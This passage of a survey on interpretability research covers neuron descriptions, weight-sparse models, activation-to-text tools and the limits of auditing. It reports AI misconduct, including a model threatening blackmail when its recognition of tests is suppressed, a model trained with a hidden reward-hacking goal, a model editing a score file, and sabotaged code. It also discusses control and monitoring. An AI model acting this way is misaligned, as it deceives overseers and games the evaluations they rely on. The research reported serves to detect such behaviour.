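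But 8% of the neurons is still a large number. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the many blocks of neurons in each layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and did not alter one further block that the model always uses. In a model with 40 such layers, keeping 320 neurons per layer would leave 12,800 neurons for every token and more than 2.5 million activations for a 200-token answer.

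inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed for each token nevertheless grew about twentyfold, because the largest Gemma has roughly 35 times as many neurons as the smallest. For someone trying to explain an answer, the number matters more than the share, and it is going the wrong way.

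The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with individual facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could read each contribution. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. I think that is fair for a single fact, but it doesn't explain how the model combines the contributions, or what it does when they conflict. Neuron descriptions also leave out everything the attention heads do.

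In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and built a tool for searching them. When the model claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, the tool turned up neurons for Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8, and for the attacks of September 11. Switching off the Bible neurons corrected the answer. But researchers at Transluce who later built on neuron descriptions found them insufficient for complex behaviour. This is strong evidence because they had good reason to want the descriptions to be enough. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, and newer descriptions that cover a neuron's effects as well as its triggers may do better.

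### How other researchers responded

Online readers received the essay unusually warmly, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

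Specialists were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model figures in October, which came from preliminary audits, but it is too dismissive of the retrained image models, and the companion paper in November added measurements. The complaint about the underlying problems is more convincing, because someone who wants to know how a model reached a decision has to trace interactions among neurons, even if each one is clearly labelled.

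Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights, or some 250,000 bits at the usual precision. A ten-word description contains perhaps 100 bits, or 0.04% of that. Much of the rest may be noise that no explanation needs to cover, but some of it determines exactly when the neuron fires and how strongly. Similarly, ARC's researchers could describe several neurons in a 432-parameter network but could not derive the network's accuracy.

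Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team already believed that networks have an orderly part, and it judges methods by what people can do with them. By that standard, neurons have a mixed record so far. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the neurons' descriptions and effects on the output, without training anything new. The neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by fine-tuning.

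The auditing result is the most promising for safety, because an auditor doesn't know beforehand what to look for and so can't train a classifier to find it. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and comparing each neuron before and after the training helped show how they hid it.

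*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is a less technical reply that praises the two Goodfire pieces, then compares them with the field's original aims. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because models can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training data, and they hoped to anticipate such problems. Descriptions that work on ordinary text could fail in those situations. The agents that made neurons fire harder than any text in a large collection did go somewhat beyond familiar material, but they were looking for the strongest examples of what a neuron was already known to do. An auditor would worry more about a rare function that nobody had noticed. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the results apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

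### Training with most weights at zero

Even if each neuron has a clear role, a neuron in an ordinary language model receives input from thousands of places. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections during training. (A transformer is the standard design for language models, built from attention heads and blocks of neurons.) After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

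The limit discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. If ten neurons share a concept, everything that uses it needs ten connections instead of the one that a dedicated neuron would require. Training still rewards accurate predictions, so the model has to use its few connections where they help most.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks with two possible next tokens. To extract a circuit, they kept the model's weights fixed and ran a second round of optimisation to learn which parts to delete. A deleted part stayed at its average value and no longer responded to the input. They looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with an average error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

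On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. Gao and colleagues could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more connections. They also ran the opposite test, disabling only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely. This test checks for self-repair, because a model with a full backup elsewhere would have kept working without the circuit.

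### How a small model closes a quotation

In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark has to close with the same kind, so the model has to track which kind came first. The circuit that does this contains two neurons, one attention head, and the few channels that carry information between them.

Both neurons are in the first layer. One responds to either kind of quotation mark, and the other has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. With the sizes simplified, they behave like this:

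| Token | Neuron that detects any mark | Neuron that tells the marks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Double mark | 1 | 1 |
| Single mark | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Several layers later, the attention head is used to predict what follows the last word of the quotation. It attends to the token where the detecting neuron was active, which is the opening mark, and copies the other neuron's value from that position. A value of 1 raises the score of the double mark, and −1 raises the score of the single mark. Each step corresponds to a handful of weights that a person can check, and the description doesn't depend on vague labels.

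Studying another circuit made it possible to predict a mistake. The circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the average for one bracket in the shorter text. This implied that the model would make mistakes on long enough lists, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. Someone who had tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to expect this.

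### The circuit from 2022

For years, the standard example of a circuit in a real language model came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research studied the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers explained this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to stop later heads from attending to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. The circuit also includes negative heads, which make the correct name less likely, and backup heads, which took over when the researchers disabled the main ones.

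The circuit by itself recovered 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". This was a large advance at the time, but the circuit's units, attention heads, were coarse. Each head has almost 200,000 weights, and "copies the remaining name" summarises what they do without explaining how. The quotation circuit consists of individual neurons and connections, and it doesn't have many backups.

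The comparison somewhat overstates the newer work's improvement, because closing a quotation is easier than working out who received a drink, and nobody had designed GPT-2 to be readable. The newer work shows how clear a circuit can be when a model is trained for clarity, but it is poor evidence that circuits in existing models would look equally clear with better tools.

### The price of a readable model

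Keeping most weights at zero makes a model less capable unless it is made much larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so irregularly scattered zeros take nearly as long to process as other numbers.

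At those rates, a sparse version of a frontier model that costs $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each answer would cost more too. This is the main reason DeepMind's pragmatic team set such work aside in 2025, saying it saw no sign that readable networks would become cheap enough for frontier use. A better chip or training method might cut the cost by a factor of ten, but a company using a sparse model would still pay at least ten times as much as its competitors for the same ability.

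The objection is strong against replacing frontier models with sparse ones, but sparse models have other uses. Gao expects small readable models to teach researchers what to look for in larger ones. Gao and colleagues also propose a more direct connection, which they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between the two models' activations at each layer. The training also requires good predictions when processing switches between the models partway through, for example from the ordinary model to the sparse one. A researcher could then change a readable feature in the sparse model, convert that change into the ordinary model's activations, and check whether the ordinary model responds as expected.

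Early results were encouraging, but the researchers presented them as preliminary. The conversions could work well even if the two models calculate differently, just as two people working on a sum can exchange notes at every line while using different methods in between. A bridged model for everything a frontier system does would also run into the cost problem. The researchers suggest building one for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. That would be cheaper, but somebody would have to decide in advance which inputs are relevant to deception, and that selection might miss an unexpected form of it.

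*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a person can explain a single weight, meaning one connection between two parts, across everything the model does with it. This is harder than explaining a circuit for one task, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The researchers tested a coding model from the OpenAI team, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and the ordinary language model Pythia-70m. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the ordinary ones.

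They add that weights of zero need no explanation, so a large share of all the weights in a sparse model is accounted for. But if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, explaining half of the rest only raises that share from 99.9% to 99.95%. The share of nonzero weights explained is therefore the better measure to track as these models grow.

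## Whether partial understanding is enough for safety

Nobody can yet fully explain a frontier model, so a developer who releases one has to rely on partial understanding. DeepMind's pragmatic team argues that this is often enough. Its leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since tried other partial methods on newer models and on a model with a planted goal. In these cases, partial understanding helped researchers find problems but was much less useful for showing that a model had none.

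### A perfect score on the safety tests

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model works as an email assistant and reads messages showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Researchers then see whether it threatens blackmail. Earlier Claude models sometimes did, but Sonnet 4.5 never does, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour across the company's existing alignment tests was 0%.

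Anthropic had reason to suspect that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised the tests, since the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that sparse autoencoder features related to tests, including one for "AI safety", became active more often as post-training went on. The model can also recognise text that a language model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of fixing the problem with more realistic tests.

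The researchers instead changed how the model represented the tests they already had. They made steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called a scenario fictional or real. Subtracting one of these vectors during a test pushed the model's activations from "fictional" towards "real". The researchers also steered with sparse autoencoder features, but DeepMind's team reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote less often that it was in a test, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

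### What the 8% measures

The vector itself might have caused the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team describes a possible case in which Sonnet 4.5 would never act badly outside a test, but the vector happened to contain something related to misalignment. Calling a scenario fictional may change more than whether the model treats it as a test, and subtracting the difference removes all of those changes. The team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but says anyone who uses the method should check for it. The team also wonders whether the model was recognising tests in particular or fictional scenarios in general.

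A random vector of the same length is a useful control because it shows whether any disturbance of that size makes the model misbehave, but it can't rule out that this particular vector contains something harmful. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, which is evidence against the idea that any interference is enough to cause it. But if recognising the test was all that stopped the model from blackmailing, those vectors should have led to blackmail too. They may have removed only what the model wrote about tests and not the recognition itself, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have had some other effect.

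How researchers choose the vector also matters. If they tried 20 and kept the one that produced the most blackmail, they would be selecting for the ability to cause blackmail. DeepMind's team therefore warns against this. Researchers should choose a vector by how well it suppresses recognition of the test, and only then look at the misbehaviour.

The best further evidence came in July 2026 from a different method, the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words. On the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers found "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's activations before it had written anything. When they switched off the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This experiment did not rely on a contrast between two prompts, so a flaw in that contrast can't explain the result. However, both experiments used the same model, and switching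 off "fictional" could have side effects. Together, the experiments make it likely that Sonnet 4.5 behaved so well partly because it recognised the tests.

Neither experiment shows how often the model would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so 8% could be too low. The scenarios are also far more likely to prompt misbehavior than most real work, so the figure could instead be much too high. It is more useful for comparing models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article on the audit, reports that the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models when researchers suppressed this recognition. So with very little understanding of the model, the researchers learned that its score of zero was misleading and that it was probably no worse than its predecessors.

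### Finding a planted goal

Anthropic could not check the 8% against a known answer. Earlier in 2025, Marks and colleagues had built a test case with a known answer by planting a hidden goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the training text included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to hide this. The model's goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

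Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

This suggests that deeper access helps, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show how much studying the model's internals helped. The DeepMind team suspected that some teams had mainly searched the data for incriminating documents, and later work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic supports this. Their automated auditors found the goal when they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when they used one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have helped largely by leading the auditors to the incriminating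 documents.

A developer whose model has a real problem might have no such documents to find. The harmful data could be extremely rare, or the problem might not come from any particular data. In a more realistic test, the auditor would try to find the goal without seeing the training data.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran that test in May 2026 with their natural language autoencoders. Each autoencoder is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the explanation alone.

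The researchers score each pair by how much of the variation in activations it recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives a squared error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their text did not convey 20–40% of the variation.

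The two copies could raise this score by developing a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the pair on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages, which produced readable text and a score of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

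### The audit without the training data

The researchers then had an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model with the planted goal. They trained the agent's interpretability tools on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

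Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs when it had a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read explanations of the activations, some of which described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

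This is much better evidence than the original game that a tool can read a hidden goal from a model's internals, but the agent failed in at least 85% of runs. If each run has a 13% chance of success, repeating the audit ten times independently would give about a 75% chance of at least one success. In a real investigation, though, someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The benchmark also used only a model with a planted goal, so it doesn't show how often the agent would report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

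The researchers also had an advantage in choosing which layer to read. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for the biases of reward models. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the goal that connected them. A real auditor investigating an unknown problem would not know which layer to use, and would have to train an expensive autoencoder for each one they tried.

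### What the explanations showed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it.

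In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception appeared in the explanations only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

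In both cases, the explanations gave the researchers an idea they could check in another way. It was harder to check whether the model recognised tests without writing about it. The explanations showed signs of such recognition in 16% of transcripts from tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

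Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this measure by checking how it changed across different situations. It was usually higher on tests than on real conversations. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. These results are good evidence that the method detects when the model recognises a test, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate. The researchers recommend using the percentages only to compare one test with another.

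The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it found less recognition than the model had openly written about. The researchers had read only 50 random tokens from each response, and some responses were thousands of tokens long. If a suspicion is visible at 10 tokens out of 5,000, a sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including one. Reading more tokens would not fully solve the problem, because even the explanations of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

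### Explanations that may be invented

The explanations often contain false details. For a short rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as training went on, so more training may not remove them.

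A reader can check what an explanation says about the text the model received, but can't check a mention of a secret plan that way. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means before relying on them. This makes sense for an investigation that starts with a suspicious transcript, but it is less useful for monitoring, where someone may have to decide quickly whether to stop a model because of one alarming sentence.

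The amount of computation required also limits the method. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation it processes, and applying it to a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An AI agent can produce far more than that on one task, so auditors would have to choose which parts to examine.

### Reading single words

The Jacobian lens takes much less compute. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that the pattern reflects a general tendency to say the word rather than the word's role in one sentence.

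In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. In a model trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary programming requests, even when the code looked unremarkable. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

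Some of these patterns affect the model's reasoning. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

These lists miss much of what a model does, and the patterns account for less than a tenth of its internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It was still using the information that the passage was Spanish, in a form the intervention did not change. If a model had learned to deceive as automatically as it writes Spanish, the lens might not detect it. The basic version of the lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

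Nanda replicated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models. He expects it to suggest explanations auditors had not thought of. He does not expect it to flag everything important reliably, predicts many false positives, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

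### Why no single method is reliable enough

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake the computation behind the words. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects this argument because it holds tests of a model's outputs to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors. Researchers usually have no known correct answer to check their findings against, and they can't easily prove that something is absent.

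Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current line of research will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people, though he says he can't predict the effects of breakthroughs by huge numbers of AI researchers. He is less pessimistic about the powerful systems that will come first.

He recommends combining imperfect methods. Developers can have a second model read the written reasoning of the model they are testing. They can also edit that reasoning so that the tested model continues as if it had concluded it was not in a test, or ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers.

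How much interpretability adds to these methods depends heavily on how much its mistakes overlap with theirs. Suppose each of three methods misses 20% of deceptive models. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of deceptive models will evade all three, and about 0.03% would evade five such methods, which is better than Nanda's standard. But suppose 5% of deceptive models evade every method for the same reason, and the other failures are independent. Each method still misses 20% by itself, but the three together miss about 5.4%, and a fourth would reduce this only to about 5.1%.

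The new tools probably share a weakness. Written reasoning shows only what a model puts into words. The Jacobian lens is designed to find concepts the model could put into words, and a natural language autoencoder depends on a copy of the model being able to describe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to verbalise. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods could detect it. So a developer who already uses these three tools might gain more from a probe or a sparse autoencoder than from another tool that produces text. Developers who train or select models against an internal signal may also make that signal less reliable.

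Buck Shlegeris and others who work on AI control instead try to limit what a model can do even if it is deceptive. In a comment on Nanda's post, one control researcher wrote that they had basically been assuming that nobody could monitor the model's written reasoning. If a model can't access the systems it would need to cause a disaster, its developers don't have to know whether it would try to cause one. But they do have to be right about the limits, and a very capable model may find a way around them that nobody had considered.

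### Finding a fault and ruling one out

One finding that holds up is enough to show that a model has a fault. In the Russian example, the researchers confirmed the cause by finding the faulty training data, and they didn't need to understand the rest of Opus 4.6 to do so. Showing that a model has no fault of a certain kind is harder, because researchers would have to rule out every place where one could be. In his post, Nanda asks how anyone would know they hadn't missed such a fault, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

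One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round the problem by building a working system from that part and leaving out the rest unexamined, along with any deception hidden there. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than 20–50% of even the small parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that a part that seems understood can still carry information in the exact sizes of its activations, and he shared the earlier sceptics' worry about how the parts might combine. He mainly doubted that anyone could understand that much of a model, but agreed that the proposal might help if someone did.

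Ordinary testing gives weaker assurance. If a model behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one case in 1,000. That may be good enough for a writing assistant, but a model handling a million conversations a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. Amodei points out that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour.

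The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers can examine this assumption with only a partial understanding of the model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit did so, and found that the model's recognition of tests was probably lowering its rate of misbehaviour. If researchers thoroughly suppressed that recognition and the rate stayed at zero, they could trust the tests more. But they would still have only an upper bound on how often the model fails in situations like the ones they tried. For much rarer failures, they would need something like ARC's estimates from a model's structure.

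Another of Nanda's commenters argued that interpretability doesn't have to list everything in a model. It would be enough to tell whether deception is high and rising or low and falling as each generation of models helps to align the next. This requires much less understanding than proving that a model isn't deceptive. But a downward trend is reassuring only if the measure still works on newer models, because deception that had become harder to detect would produce the same trend. Researchers could use model organisms to help check this, by planting the same fault in each generation and testing whether the tools still find it.

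The strongest assurance is a mathematical proof, but so far researchers have managed this only for very small models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a minimum accuracy for each of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every possible input would also prove such a result, but the number of inputs grows quickly, and four numbers from 1 to 64 already give almost 17 million. The researchers used their understanding of the models' mechanisms to shorten the proofs. They compared 102 proof strategies by how long the proof was and how close its guarantee came to the model's real accuracy.

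A proof about a language model's honesty would have to cover vastly more inputs than a proof about finding the largest number. It would also need an exact definition of deception, which, unlike "the largest number," doesn't have one. A definition that left out some form of deception would leave the same gap in the proof. Even someone who understood every part of a model would therefore have to decide what counts as deceiving a user before guaranteeing that the model never does it.

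## How research should be chosen and how much time there is

No current method can show that a frontier model is free of deception, so interpretability researchers have to choose which unfinished line of work to continue. Their choices depend partly on how they think discoveries happen and partly on how soon they expect to need the results.

### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to DeepMind's shift toward pragmatic interpretability with a story about glassmaking. David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, first told the story in a short workshop talk in December 2025.

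Bau sorts his laboratory's research by purpose. Some of it aims to catch deception by comparing a model's output with what the model represents internally. He calls this the most pragmatic work and expects to see more of it. He thinks it is more important to help people go on understanding the world as AI spreads, because otherwise AI might "make us all dumb". Researchers could, for example, find something a model has learned that no person knows, and teach it to people. The third purpose, the one he set out to defend, is scientific. He argues that the human mind was the only example of rational thought until now, and that AI is a second. Researchers can take AI apart, so they can use experiments to study what thinking or belief is.

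Of Bau's three purposes, catching deception most directly serves the DeepMind team's goal of making AGI go well. Someone who cares more about the other two purposes can therefore reject the team's choice of projects without disputing its view of how to make AGI safe.

Bau advises studying AI the way Galileo studied the sky, by looking where there is no practical reason to look. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, ground his own lenses from Murano glass, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships too far away to see with the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw Jupiter's moons.

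A reader called Davi objected that the essay made this sound like idle curiosity, when Galileo had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, wrote that "some questions are more important than others", and edited a paragraph to say more about Copernicus, who had proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, a theory Galileo already found compelling.

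With that correction, the story is less of a problem for the DeepMind team. Galileo had a question, and his observations could count for or against an answer. He also made progress quickly. He first noticed the small stars beside Jupiter on 7 January 1610 and concluded within about a week that they moved with the planet. But the moons' main practical use, helping surveyors work out longitude, came decades later. The DeepMind team asks for both early signs of progress and useful results within ten years, and Galileo could have met only the first demand. The story also leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere, so it can't show how often this kind of research succeeds.

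### Ngo and Shah on how progress happens

Richard Ngo, who had used the example of electricity against Segerie in 2023, made a similar case in the first comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He distrusts choosing projects by their theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to a good outcome) or by whether they will be useful within ten years. He thinks such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out.

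Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, which he thinks was the aim of ambitious interpretability. He thinks pragmatic interpretability is meant to be engineering but may become mainly a way to persuade people. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might help fix the models, or it might end up producing evidence for politicians and company leaders.

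Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work could succeed should generally prefer it. When Ngo explained that he was contrasting science with engineering, Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included much of what most people call science.

Ngo's distrust goes further, because he is unsure whether most safety work does more good than harm. He thinks almost the only robustly good parts of the field are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. Shah answered that any work, including science, can backfire, but that incremental safety work as a whole still substantially reduces expected risk.

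Interpretability probably doesn't deserve this exemption. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries people. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists better image models among the benefits of looking inside networks, and more capable models are not obviously safer. A complete account of how networks work might teach developers even more about building powerful ones.

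Shah also thought Ngo's opinions fitted together badly, because Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50% but expects little from incremental work. Shah pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On a standard curve of this kind, work that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55% would raise a 0.7% chance only to about 0.85%. Incremental work should therefore look almost useless to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, but not to someone with Ngo's estimate.

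Ngo accepted that his combination of views is rare. Shah allowed for some exceptions, such as a world in which people can hardly tell which changes are improvements. Ngo believes something close to this about much of the field, so the curve doesn't settle their disagreement. They would need evidence about whether particular kinds of safety work have helped, and neither offered much.

### Two weeks at a time

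DeepMind's post had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. The team thinks basic science might produce a few discoveries worth far more than anything a planned project could deliver. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this possibility, but they agree that some of the field should ideally do basic science. They also think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so more researchers should probably move towards pragmatism. The post gives no figures to support this impression.

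The team's own projects offer evidence for both sides. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts when they stumbled on features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to a simple question. In another project, team members read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the model sometimes recognized tests and expressed frustration in odd ways, including "My trust in reality is fading". But they report that the work was much less productive before they had a goal.

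To keep exploration from going on indefinitely, the team sets a time limit in advance and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Every few days, the researchers review what they have found. When the time runs out, they look for a proxy task that could test their ideas, and ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they have no such task, they may extend the project once, with a new limit. The team describes the time limit as a check, after which researchers can continue if they see progress or try another approach to the same problem. It accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

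Whether two weeks is a good limit depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in 20 is good and shows promise within two weeks. A researcher who spends two weeks on each idea can try 25 in a year and has a 72% chance of finding at least one good one. A researcher who spends ten weeks on each can try five and has a 23% chance. But if good ideas take ten weeks to show promise, the faster researcher will abandon them all. Christina Lu's project on the character that chatbots play took a month or two to reach its first practical idea, so a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended it.

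The remaining disagreement is narrower than the one between Ngo and Shah. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one side suggested that it might be enough that an approach "seems promising" and that reality will provide some feedback. DeepMind's rules for exploration allow for that. They mainly add a deadline for the feedback and require it to come from something other than the researchers' own interpretability tools. For example, finding that a vector makes a model blackmail more often counts as better evidence than finding a feature whose label mentions tests.

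### If powerful AI is near

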